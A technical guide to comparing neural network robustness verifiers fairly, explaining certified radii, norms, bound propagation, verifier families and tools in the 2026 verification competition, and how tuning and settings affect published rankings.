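# How to compare neural network robustness verifiers fairly on certified radius and runtime across the l_inf, l_2 and l_1 norms

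## What a robustness verifier computes

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, to one of several classes. Small, deliberate changes to the input can switch the class, and a person often would not notice them. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example and an algorithm that searches for one an attack. A failed attack does not rule out an adversarial example, since a better attack may find one. A robustness verifier uses the network's weights to prove mathematically that no change below a certain size alters the prediction.

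People compare verifiers by how large an input change their proofs cover and how long those proofs take. Both depend on the norm used to measure the change.

### Margins, norms and balls

Write the classifier as a function f that turns an input x with d coordinates into K scores, one per class. The network predicts the class c with the highest score. For each rival class j, the margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the rival:

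g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

The prediction stays at c as long as every margin is positive. Definitions differ on whether a margin of exactly zero counts as a changed prediction, but this affects only the boundary between classes, not the distance to it.

Verifiers measure δ, the difference between the changed input and the original, in one of three norms. The l_inf norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, the l_2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A change of 0.1 to each of ten pixels has size 0.1 in l_inf, about 0.32 in l_2 and 1 in l_1. A change of 1 to a single pixel has size 1 in all three norms, so the two changes are equally large under l_1 but differ by a factor of ten under l_inf.

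The choice of norm determines what kind of change the proof covers. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, describe the smallest successful perturbations under l_inf as slight changes to all features. Under l_1 they change few features, in the extreme case only one, and l_2 falls in between. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as part of the specification, so the statement "this network is robust" is incomplete without them.

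An l_p ball is the set of all inputs within a given radius of the original input, measured in the l_p norm. In two dimensions, the l_inf ball is a square, the l_2 ball is a disc, and the l_1 ball is a square rotated 45 degrees.

### The true distance and the bounds on either side

Ideally, a verifier would compute the minimal adversarial distance, which is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. For most networks nobody can compute this distance, but we can compute lower and upper bounds on it.

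A certified radius is a radius within which a tool has proved that the prediction cannot change. The ball of that radius contains no adversarial example, so the nearest one cannot be closer. An attack distance is the distance to an adversarial example that a search has actually found. The nearest adversarial example cannot be farther away than one already in hand. Hence, for every input and every norm:

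certified radius ≤ minimal adversarial distance ≤ attack distance

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out these definitions formally. (A reader who looks them up should know that the definition of the upper bound has its inequality printed the wrong way round.)

Values for all three quantities exist only for very small networks. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested a toy classifier of handwritten digits with 20 neurons per layer. Under l_inf, averaged over 100 images, their tool Fast-Lin certified a radius of 0.0309. The exact distance was 0.0777, and the best attack found examples at 0.0806. The attack distance was about 4 percent above the exact distance, while the certified radius was only 40 percent of the exact distance, so nearly all of the gap came from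 the verifier. Under l_2, the same network had a certified radius of 0.628 and an attack distance of 1.196, but no exact value, because the exact solver they used handled only l_inf. Without an exact value, the gap alone doesn't show whether the verifier or the attack is weak.

These averages are for targeted distances. For each image, the experimenters drew one rival class at random and considered the distance to the nearest input of that class. The untargeted distance is the smallest targeted distance over all rival classes, so it is never larger than any of them. *CNN-Cert* (2018), which extends the same technique to convolutional networks, defines both versions. A table that lists targeted radii for one tool and untargeted radii for another compares different quantities.

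Some published scores resemble certified radii but are not proven bounds. The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues estimates a lower bound from gradients sampled around the input. On the toy network it averaged 0.0428, a good estimate, above the certified value and below the exact one. But sampling can miss the steepest point, so the score may exceed the true distance on a particular input without any sign of the error.

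### A linear classifier worked in full

For a linear classifier the exact distance has a closed form, and the role of the norm is easy to see. Take two input coordinates and two classes. Suppose that the margin at the original input is 10 and that its weights are (3, 4). After a change δ = (δ1, δ2) the margin becomes

10 + 3·δ1 + 4·δ2

An adversary looks for the smallest input perturbation δ that reduces the classification margin to zero. How much a perturbation of size r can reduce the margin depends on the norm used to measure it.

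Under l_inf, each coordinate can move by up to r independently. Lowering both by r reduces the margin the most, by 3r + 4r = 7r, so the margin reaches zero at r = 10/7, about 1.43.

Under l_2, the margin falls fastest in the direction opposite the weight vector, which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. A step of length r in that direction lowers the margin by 5r, so the margin of 10 reaches zero at a distance of 10/5 = 2.

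Under l_1, the absolute changes to the coordinates can sum to at most r. The adversary has the largest effect, 4r, by changing only the second coordinate, which has the larger weight. The distance is therefore 10/4 = 2.5.

The numbers 7, 5 and 4 are the l_1, l_2 and l_inf norms of the weight vector, which are dual to the l_inf, l_2 and l_1 norms that measure the perturbation. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of size r changes a linear function by at most r times the dual norm of its weights, and for each norm some perturbation reaches this bound. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore the margin divided by the dual norm. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed form of this kind to project a point onto a plane in any norm. With more than two classes, Hein and Andriushchenko compute the ratio for every other class, using the difference between the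 two classes' weight vectors, and take the smallest.

Measuring each of the three nearest boundary points in all three norms gives a useful check:

| Change δ | Size in l_inf | Size in l_2 | Size in l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.43, −1.43), nearest under l_inf | 1.43 | 2.02 | 2.86 |
| (−1.2, −1.6), nearest under l_2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| (0, −2.5), nearest under l_1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The smallest entry in each column is at the nearest point in that norm. The same classifier therefore has three different radii at the same input, and a larger radius in one norm does not make it more robust than a smaller radius in another. The differences between the radii grow with the number of coordinates. If all 784 pixels of a digit image carried equal weight, the l_2 distance would be 28 times the l_inf distance, and the l_1 distance would be 784 times the l_inf distance.

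The calculation doesn't restrict the input, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. This limit can rule out the nearest point on the decision boundary and so increase the true distance.

For curved classifiers, a similar formula replaces the dual norm of the weights with a Lipschitz constant of the margin, which bounds how fast the margin can change per unit of input distance. The margin divided by that constant is a certified radius. A constant valid over the whole input space is usually far too pessimistic, so Hein and Andriushchenko bound the gradient only within a ball around the input. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Computing the constant exactly does not avoid the difficulty of the problem, since *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this is NP-hard for all three norms, even for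 two-layer networks.

### Why exact computation is hard

Most verification work concerns networks with the ReLU activation, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once this choice is fixed for every neuron, the network is linear. Checking whether an l_inf or l_1 ball contains an adversarial example with that pattern of choices is then a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But a network with n neurons can have up to 2^n patterns.

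The problem is NP-complete, which means that a "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Katz and colleagues first published the result for ReLU networks in 2017, together with their exact solver Reluplex. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) agreed with the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the adversarial input as the short proof without showing that such an input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, because a linear program can then quickly check whether a matching adversarial input exists.

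For the other half, they translate 3SAT logic puzzles into networks. A 3SAT puzzle asks for true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. One of their constructions needs a single hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the output adds up the distance of each input from 1/2, then subtracts a penalty for each unsatisfied clause. With n variables, the output is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and no clause incurs a penalty. This is possible if and only if the puzzle has a solution. The permitted inputs form an l_inf ball of radius 1/2 around the point with all coordinates 1/2. If we take n/2 minus the output as the margin, we have an ordinary robustness question, so a fast exact verifier would solve every such puzzle quickly.

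Strictly speaking, NP-completeness applies to deciding whether a ball contains an adversarial example. A verifier decides the complement, whether the ball contains none, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that this problem is in co-NP for l_1 and l_inf. The proof does not extend to l_2, because the l_2 ball has a quadratic constraint and the program is no longer linear. The l_2 problem is no easier, though, because the paper also shows how to convert l_1 and l_inf instances into l_2 instances in polynomial time.

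Approximating the distance is also hard. In the Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an l_1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. The hardness is also not limited to networks with finely tuned weights. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, exact verification remains intractable even after random noise is added to every weight.

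All of these are worst-case statements, and many practical instances are much easier. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball requires no case split. Only unstable neurons, whose inputs may change sign within the ball, multiply the number of cases, and a small ball leaves few of them. The same network can therefore be quick to verify at one radius and impractical to verify at a slightly larger one.

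### Sound and complete tools

A tool is sound if it never certifies a false statement. It is complete if, given enough time, it determines whether every instance is robust. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) explains the distinction using the smallest margin over the ball. A tool that finds this minimum exactly is sound and complete. One that finds only a lower bound on it is sound but incomplete. If the bound is positive, the input is robust, but if it is negative, the tool must report "unknown".

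Mixed-integer programming, one complete method, gives each unstable neuron a variable that is 0 if the neuron is inactive and 1 if it is active. A general-purpose solver then searches the combinations. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), the method can minimise the distance in l_1, l_2 or l_inf without any additional integer variables. Another complete method, branch and bound, splits an undecided problem into smaller cases, for example by fixing one neuron as active and then as inactive, and bounds each case until all are settled or time runs out. Complete methods are guaranteed to reach an answer only if they have unlimited time. Under a time limit they can also return "unknown", and on a large network they may do so often.

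### Bound propagation on one hidden layer

Most fast verifiers carry linear upper and lower bounds through the layers of the network, a technique known as bound propagation. A network small enough to work by hand shows the steps. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and the margin

g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 + 3 and z2 = x1 − x2

The original input is (0, 0), where the margin is 3. Let the ball be an l_inf ball of radius ε.

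1. Bound each neuron. Both neurons are linear in the input, so the dual norm gives their ranges. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have l_1 norm 2. Thus z1 lies between 3 − 2ε and 3 + 2ε, and z2 between −2ε and 2ε. For ε below 1.5 the first neuron is always active and its ReLU has no effect. The second is unstable.

2. Replace the activation by lines. For a neuron with range from l to u, where l is negative and u positive, Fast-Lin encloses ReLU(z) between two parallel lines: u/(u − l) · z from below and u/(u − l) · (z − l) from above. This is a relaxation, a simpler function that encloses the true one. Here ReLU(z2) enters the margin with a minus sign, so a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line, which is z2/2 + ε.

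3. Substitute back to the input. The margin is at least (x1 + x2 + 3) − (x1 − x2)/2 − ε, which simplifies to 3 − ε + x1/2 + 3·x2/2.

4. Apply the dual norm. The problem is now the linear one from before. The weights (1/2, 3/2) have l_1 norm 2, so the smallest value over the ball is 3 − ε − 2ε = 3 − 3ε.

This is positive for every ε below 1, so the certified radius is 1. The true minimum is 3 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1.5, so the certified radius is a third smaller than the true one. The whole gap comes from step 2, which replaced a bent line with a straight one.

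Only steps 1 and 4 depend on the norm. Repeating them with the other dual norms gives:

| Norm | Range of z2 | Proved lower bound on the margin | Certified radius | Minimal adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | ±2ε | 3 − 3ε | 1 | 1.5 |
| l_2 | ±1.41ε | 3 − 2.29ε | 1.31 | 1.5 |
| l_1 | ±ε | 3 − 2ε | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The nearest adversarial point, (0, −1.5), is the same in all three norms and equally far away in each. The certified radii differ only because of the method, so they don't show that the network resists l_1 changes better than l_inf changes. The order in this table also doesn't carry over to larger networks. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, found bound propagation surprisingly loose under l_2 because it encloses the l_2 ball in a box.

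In a deeper network, the tool treats each neuron of the second layer as the output of a smaller network, computes its range by the same four steps, and moves on to the next layer. Ranges that are too wide produce looser lines, so errors tend to build up with depth. The running time still stays polynomial. On toy networks, Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times as fast as Reluplex, but its radii were two to three times smaller than the exact ones.

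### Two questions a tool may answer

Some tools take a radius as input and check whether it is safe. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs tools from different research groups on shared benchmarks of this form. Its basic unit is the instance, for example one digit classifier with one image, one radius and one time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The results over a set of test images give the verified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the tool proves robust at that radius.

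Fast-Lin and CNN-Cert compute the largest radius they can certify for each input, and this radius is usually averaged over the test inputs. A tool that checks one given radius can also find the largest radius it can certify if it is run repeatedly at different radii, which takes correspondingly more time.

The same tools can rank differently on the two questions. Suppose tool A certifies a radius of 0.9 on each of two correctly classified images, while tool B certifies 1.1 on one and 0.3 on the other. A has the higher average radius, 0.9 to 0.7. At a fixed radius of 1, B has a verified accuracy of 50 percent and A has zero. At a radius of 0.5, A has 100 percent and B still has 50.

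## Choosing the tools and configuring them

Two verifiers belong in the same table only if they prove the same kind of statement about the same network. Some tools called robustness verifiers don't meet this condition, and the ranking of those that do can depend on their settings.

### How each family reaches its answer

Bound propagation is the fastest of the deterministic families, and its methods differ in what they propagate through the layers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. CROWN and Fast-Lin both keep linear bounds, but CROWN chooses the slope of the lower line separately for each unstable ReLU. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that give the best final bound. Other tools propagate a zonotope, which is a centre point plus a sum of line segments, or a star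 set, which adds linear constraints to such a description. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software includes an interface to these algorithms, classifies CROWN and α-CROWN as incomplete.

Branch and bound repairs what a single relaxation loses. The small network of the previous section had the margin ReLU(x1 + x2 + 3) − ReLU(x1 − x2). For the l_inf ball of radius 1.2 around (0, 0), bound propagation proves only that the margin is at least 3 − 3·1.2 = −0.6, which leaves the question open. Now split on the sign of x1 − x2:

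- If x1 − x2 is negative, the second ReLU outputs zero. The margin is then x1 + x2 + 3, which is at least 0.6 in the ball.
- If x1 − x2 is positive, the margin is 3 + 2·x2, which is also at least 0.6.

Both cases are safe, so the ball is safe. The same split works at every radius below 1.5, so it raises the certified radius from 1 to the true value of 1.5, but it requires bounding two extra cases. α-CROWN alone would not have helped here, because the margin depended only on the upper line, whose slope is fixed.

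Each further split can double the number of cases. α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier that combines α-CROWN with branch and bound, processes tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). In the tutorial, the verifier splits the input region instead of the neurons. This suits controllers with a handful of inputs, but halving every side of the input region for a 784-pixel image would produce 2^784 pieces. Splitting neurons eventually ends in a ReLU network, because the network is linear once every neuron has a fixed state. Splitting a sigmoid curve never makes it exactly linear, so MathWorks describes β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound part, as complete only for networks whose activations are all piecewise linear.

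Mixed-integer programming (MIP) hands the same case distinction to a general solver. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, output y and a variable a that is either 0 or 1, the encoding is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = z. The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, and this relaxation is tighter when l and u are closer together. For smaller networks, the α,β-CROWN team therefore computes l and u with α-CROWN before passing the problem to a MIP solver, as Ladner and colleagues report.

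Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), such as Marabou and NeuralSAT, treat the state of each ReLU as a logical variable. They fix some states, use linear arithmetic to check whether the combination is still possible, and record a rule that excludes any impossible combination so the search never repeats it. An improvement that works in one verifier may do less in another. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) added the same techniques to Marabou and α,β-CROWN. One of them, vivification, took effect nearly every time in Marabou but only sometimes in α,β-CROWN.

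Semidefinite programming (SDP) keeps information about pairs of neurons that verifiers lose when they bound each neuron separately with lines. The equation y = max(0, z) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. These conditions are linear in the entries of a matrix that holds the products of all pairs of variables. Such a matrix must have rank one. This requirement makes the problem hard, so the relaxation replaces it with the weaker requirement that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. With 1,000 neurons, the matrix has about a million entries.

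Rosen (2026), in *$(\text{DNN})^2$*, tightens the SDP relaxation by also requiring the matrix entries to be non-negative. The resulting bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard SDP method and often matched the exact solution. At practical sizes the program is too large for standard interior-point solvers, so Rosen writes the matrix as a product of smaller factors. This makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a value above the true minimum. The result counts as a proof only if a separate procedure certifies that the solver reached the global optimum.

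Lipschitz methods compute a radius by dividing the margin by a bound on how fast the margin can change. The standard way to get a good bound is to solve a large SDP. Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, break that SDP into small problems and solve them in sequence, so computation time grows linearly with depth. Their variants that use information about the input region give tighter constants than global methods, and all their values are strict upper bounds, so a radius computed from them is certified.

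### What the SoK study found across families

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) classified these families and benchmarked more than 20 approaches to verification and robust training. The table below gives the largest image dataset that each family could handle at the time, and how its running time grows for a network with l layers of w neurons each. The datasets range from MNIST's small grey images of digits, through the colour images of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, to ImageNet's full-size photographs.

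| Family | Answer | Largest dataset | Growth of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT | complete | MNIST | 2^(l·w) |
| MIP, branch and bound | complete | CIFAR-10 | 2^(l·w) |
| SDP | incomplete | CIFAR-10 | polynomial |
| Linear bounds, zonotopes | incomplete | Tiny ImageNet | l·w³ |
| Intervals, general Lipschitz bounds | incomplete | Tiny ImageNet | l·w² |
| Randomized smoothing with S samples | incomplete, probabilistic | ImageNet | S·l·w² |

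Li and colleagues ranked the deterministic incomplete methods from loosest to tightest: general Lipschitz bounds, intervals, zonotopes, linear bounds, linear programming, SDP, and relaxations that treat several neurons together. The order from zonotopes to linear programming assumes that the methods start from the same bounds on the hidden neurons. A tool that computes those bounds more precisely can give a tighter result than one from a nominally tighter family.

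The verifier families that scaled best mostly gave the loosest bounds, and Li and colleagues called this trade-off the main obstacle in the field. The trade-off also depended on how the network was trained. Complete methods could certify high robustness for small networks trained against attacks, while most incomplete methods could not certify the same networks.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. For example, it listed SDP only under l_inf, but SDP-CROWN has since applied semidefinite constraints under l_2. Its best verified accuracies were 89 percent on MNIST at an l_inf radius of 0.3 and 51 percent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, called the benchmark outdated because newer training methods had passed 93 and 62 percent.

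### Tools available in 2026

The table lists the thirteen tools that took part in the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, and two others that matter for l_2 and l_1. If a team's description lists no activations, the table gives those in the benchmarks the team entered, though its tool may not have solved those benchmarks.

| Tool | Main method | How it settles hard cases | Activations | Norms |
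|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation | splits neurons or inputs; MIP on small networks | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric, max pooling | l_inf, l_2, l_1 |
| vibecheck | bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets | branch and bound; MIP | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax | l_inf |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | splits inputs or ReLUs | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor | l_inf |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with relaxations | clause learning | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax | l_inf |
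| NNV | star sets | exact analysis; also a probabilistic mode | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax | l_inf |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes | exact analysis; also a probabilistic mode | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax | l_inf |
| CORA | zonotopes | splits inputs and neurons | ReLU, sigmoid | l_inf |
| Bright | bound propagation | branch and bound | ReLU | l_inf |
| ACT | abstract execution | branch and bound | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax | l_inf |
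| nnenum | star sets | exact analysis | ReLU | l_inf |
| Agate | intervals | splits inputs | most common operators | l_inf |
| SuperSimple | CROWN, then α-CROWN | returns "unknown" | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax | l_inf |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | returns "unknown" or an unproven answer | any | l_inf |
| SDP-CROWN | bound propagation with SDP constraints | returns a lower bound | ReLU | l_2 |
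| CNN-Cert | bound propagation | returns a lower bound | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, arctan | l_inf, l_2, l_1 |

For most tools, the norm column has the fewest entries in the table because the competition describes robustness problems as boxes, which are l_inf balls or stretched versions of them. An entry of l_inf therefore shows established use, and the tool may be able to handle other norms with extra programming. A star set can describe an l_1 ball exactly because the ball's faces are flat, but it can only enclose an l_2 ball. When the input has three or more coordinates, a zonotope cannot describe either ball exactly and can only enclose it.

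The activation column matters as much. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions* notes that most formal verification methods handle only ReLU networks, while convex relaxations extend to sigmoid and tanh. In practice, comparing all the tools on one network means choosing a ReLU network, and the resulting ranking will not carry over to other activations.

Licences also limit the choice of tools. CORA and NNV need MATLAB, several tools need the commercial solver Gurobi for some or all problems, and PyRAT is closed source but has a free licence for academic research.

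### Results that need a table of their own

Bound propagation, branch and bound, MIP, SMT, SDP and Lipschitz bounds all give deterministic proofs about the unmodified network. Their certified radii can be compared directly if every tool uses the same network, inputs and norm. Other methods give different kinds of guarantee, so their radii are not directly comparable with these.

Randomized smoothing certifies an averaged classifier. Take a network f and a noise level σ. At an input x, the smoothed classifier predicts the class that f returns most often when one adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. If that class has probability p, with p above 1/2, the smoothed prediction cannot change within the l_2 radius

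σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the tool runs f on many noisy copies of x and derives a lower bound on p that holds with, say, 99.9 percent confidence.

The number of copies limits the radius. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f returns the same class on every copy, the best possible outcome. With 1,000 copies, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.9931, and the certified radius is about 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the bound rises to 0.99993 and the radius to about 1.91. The classifier is the same, so the larger radius comes entirely from a hundred times as much computation.

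Li and colleagues define a probabilistic verifier as one that rejects each non-robust input with at least a given probability, such as 99.9 percent. At that confidence, 10,000 attempts to certify non-robust inputs should produce at most ten false certificates on average. Even a correct certificate doesn't prove that the original network f is robust, since f may have an adversarial example very close to x that the averaging hides. A smoothing result can therefore share a table with other smoothing results at the same confidence and sample count, but not with a radius that α,β-CROWN proves for f.

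In a 1-Lipschitz network, every layer is constrained so that the vector of class scores never moves farther, in l_2, than the input does. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 times the input distance, so the margin between the top two scores, divided by √2, is a certified radius. A margin of 1 gives a radius of 0.71. This proof is deterministic and needs only a single run of the network. But the radius is large because training made the network smooth, and the same formula is useless on an ordinary network. Listing the radius beside a branch-and-bound result on a standard network therefore compares two training methods as well as two verifiers. A fair test runs every verifier on the 1-Lipschitz network too, and reports the results for that network separately.

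The CLEVER score, from the previous section, is only an estimate. CLEVER measures the steepness of the margin at batches of random points, using the dual norm, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to those maxima to estimate the greatest steepness anywhere in the ball, and divides the margin by this estimate to get the score. The error can be large. Suppose the margin is 1 at the input and falls with slope 1 almost everywhere, except in a strip of width 0.01 at distance 0.2, where the slope is 100. If no sample lands in the strip, the score is about 1, while the true distance is about 0.21. CLEVER can help show where a certified radius might be increased, but it should not be included in a ranking of certified radii.

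Some tools mix proofs with weaker answers. NNV and n2v include a mode based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of inputs to bound the outputs. Its guarantee is only probabilistic and applies to further inputs drawn at random, not to the worst input an adversary could find. SobolBox searches for the extremes of the network's output and may report that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its author calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". A comparison should record which mode produced each answer and count only the proofs.

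Attack results should be separated in the same way. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) points out that stronger attacks later weakened many defences that had seemed successful. Most verifiers still begin with an attack, because an adversarial example settles an instance at once. In the α,β-CROWN experiments of *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, the initial attack solved every instance that had an adversarial example, before branch and bound started. A score that combines proofs and counterexamples therefore partly measures the quality of this attack, which does not increase a certified radius.

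### Fixing the version and the settings

A comparison needs the commit hash of every tool, which identifies one exact state of the source code, because a tool's name can refer to more than one version. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, keeps a separate copy of its code for the competition and asks people to use the main version for everything else. The other twelve entries in the 2026 competition each list a commit hash. The comparison also needs each tool's solver and numerical library versions, complete settings file and random seeds.

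A verifier's settings can change the certified radius as well as the running time. For example, Alberti's *Merge branch 'feature/michele/abcrown-config' into 'master'* adds an α,β-CROWN configuration file to the verification platform CAISAR for ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The file switches off the initial incomplete pass, processes 1,000 cases at a time, allows ten optimisation steps and makes neurons share slopes. According to a comment in the file, sharing slopes "produces slightly looser bounds". These settings may well suit networks with five inputs, but someone who reuses them for an image classifier is testing α,β-CROWN with settings that weren't chosen for that task.

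Settings can affect soundness too. *SATUNE* (Koc, Mordahl and colleagues, 2021) describes software verification options that trade performance, precision and soundness against one another, and notes that users often keep the defaults because the options are hard to understand. The experimenter should remove any option that weakens the proof before tuning begins, because a search for larger radii will tend to select it.

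König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, applied automated configuration to MIP-based verifiers and reduced the CPU time of one of them, Venus, on ACAS Xu by a factor of 2.97. A gap of that size between two published tools could disappear if someone tuned the slower one. No single configuration was best on every instance. One ran 500 times as fast as the default on one instance but timed out on another. A portfolio of several configurations avoids this problem but uses more processors or more time, which the comparison has to count as part of the tool's resource use.

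Tuning also affects the bounds. For sigmoid and tanh networks, an automated search found better parameters for a familiar kind of enclosing line, which improved the average lower bound by 25 percent over the previous best method.

### How under-tuned baselines inflate progress

The best evidence on unequal tuning comes from certified training, which adjusts a network's weights so that a verifier can prove more about it. Researchers in that field often copied the results of older methods from earlier papers, even when the verifier and its time limit differed. Mao and colleagues re-implemented six methods in one library, CTBench. They used the same network architecture and verifier for all six, searched systematically for good settings for each, and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The table gives the verified accuracy, in percent, on Tiny ImageNet at an l_inf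 radius of 1/255.

| Training method | Earlier papers | CTBench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 17.87 | 19.82 | +1.95 |
| CROWN-IBP | 17.93 | 22.14 | +4.21 |
| SABR | 20.46 | 20.96 | +0.50 |
| TAPS | 20.82 | 21.58 | +0.76 |
| STAPS | 22.16 | 22.31 | +0.15 |
| MTL-IBP | 26.09 | 27.73 | +1.64 |

CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, moved from fifth place to third, overtaking two 2023 methods that had appeared to beat it by almost three points. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best method's lead over plain IBP fell from 0.52 points to 0.15. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank only from 10.4 points to 8.4.

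These figures show how much a ranking can depend on the care each method receives, although they do not isolate the effect of tuning, because the library changed the code, the training schedule and the settings together. Authors have an obvious reason to take more care with their own method than with a baseline.

Even with equal tuning effort, evaluators must still decide what to tune for. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object that CTBench tuned each method to one compromise, which often favoured verified accuracy at the expense of accuracy on unchanged images. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verified accuracy rose from 62.84 to 63.61 percent in CTBench, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 79.24 to 77.86 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on the user.

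Kaulen and colleagues instead search for each method's Pareto front, the configurations for which raising either ordinary or certified accuracy would lower the other. They fix the evaluation budget, run the search with three random seeds and guide it with a fast incomplete verifier. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave the stronger guarantees.

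Settings that certify a larger radius usually take longer to run. For example, α-CROWN is faster with ten optimisation steps than with a hundred, but it usually certifies a smaller radius. If one tool runs with ten steps and another with a hundred, the first will probably look faster and the second tighter, mostly because of those settings. Running each tool at several settings and plotting certified radius against runtime gives a curve for each tool. A tool is clearly better if its curve lies above the other's throughout. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the time available.

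### Tuning by the authors, or no tuning

VNN-COMP lets developers set the parameters for their own tools, which is reasonable because a modern verifier combines several methods, and its developers know which of them suit a network with five inputs and which suit an image classifier with thousands. If an outsider chooses poor settings, the results may reflect those settings more than the tool's capabilities. The NNV team, for instance, selects a different sequence of analyses for each benchmark, starting with a coarse or an exact method depending on the size of the problem. With a single fixed sequence, NNV would waste time on easy networks or run out of time on hard ones.

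When authors tune their own tools, the results include their labour, which a later user does not get. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead tests tools from the position of an expert who can install and run them but makes few or no changes to their configuration. NeuralSAT's developers present untuned use as an advantage, stating that their tool needs no parameter tuning and runs on the wide range of competition benchmarks "out of the box". That convenience does not imply that the default settings are the best ones for NeuralSAT. An untuned comparison also favours tools whose defaults happen to fit the test networks.

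Running each verifier both tuned and untuned gives estimates of what an expert can achieve with it and what a newcomer will get. Reporting both takes little more than the extra computing time, and the difference between the two results is also useful to a reader choosing a tool.

An untuned baseline helps in interpreting both sets of results. Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple for this purpose. It runs a standard attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops there even if the instance is still unsolved. If SuperSimple solves almost every instance, the benchmark cannot separate modern verifiers. A more elaborate tool that takes longer than SuperSimple probably has unnecessary overhead or poor settings.

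### Giving every tool the same chance

Tuning on the test inputs makes a tool look better than it is. Suppose that 20 configurations of a tool are equally good over all possible images, and that their average radii on the chosen test images vary independently around the common value with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The best of the 20 will appear about 3.7 percent better than it really is. A rival with only one configuration gets no such advantage, and a difference of 3 or 4 percent can easily decide which verifier ranks higher.

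VNN-COMP limits how far participants can tune their tools to the test instances. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), participants had to choose their parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. They could still adapt their tools to the networks, which they knew in advance. To measure how a tool behaves on unfamiliar networks, an experimenter has to keep some networks out of the tuning as well.

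A procedure that treats the tools alike could run as follows:

1. Set aside tuning images, and if possible tuning networks, that do not appear in the test.
2. For each tool, list the options open to tuning, and exclude any that make its answers unsound.
3. Give every tool the same number of trial runs, the same total computing time and the same goal, such as the largest average certified radius within 60 seconds per image.
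4. Freeze the chosen settings, publish them, and run the test once with these and once with the defaults.

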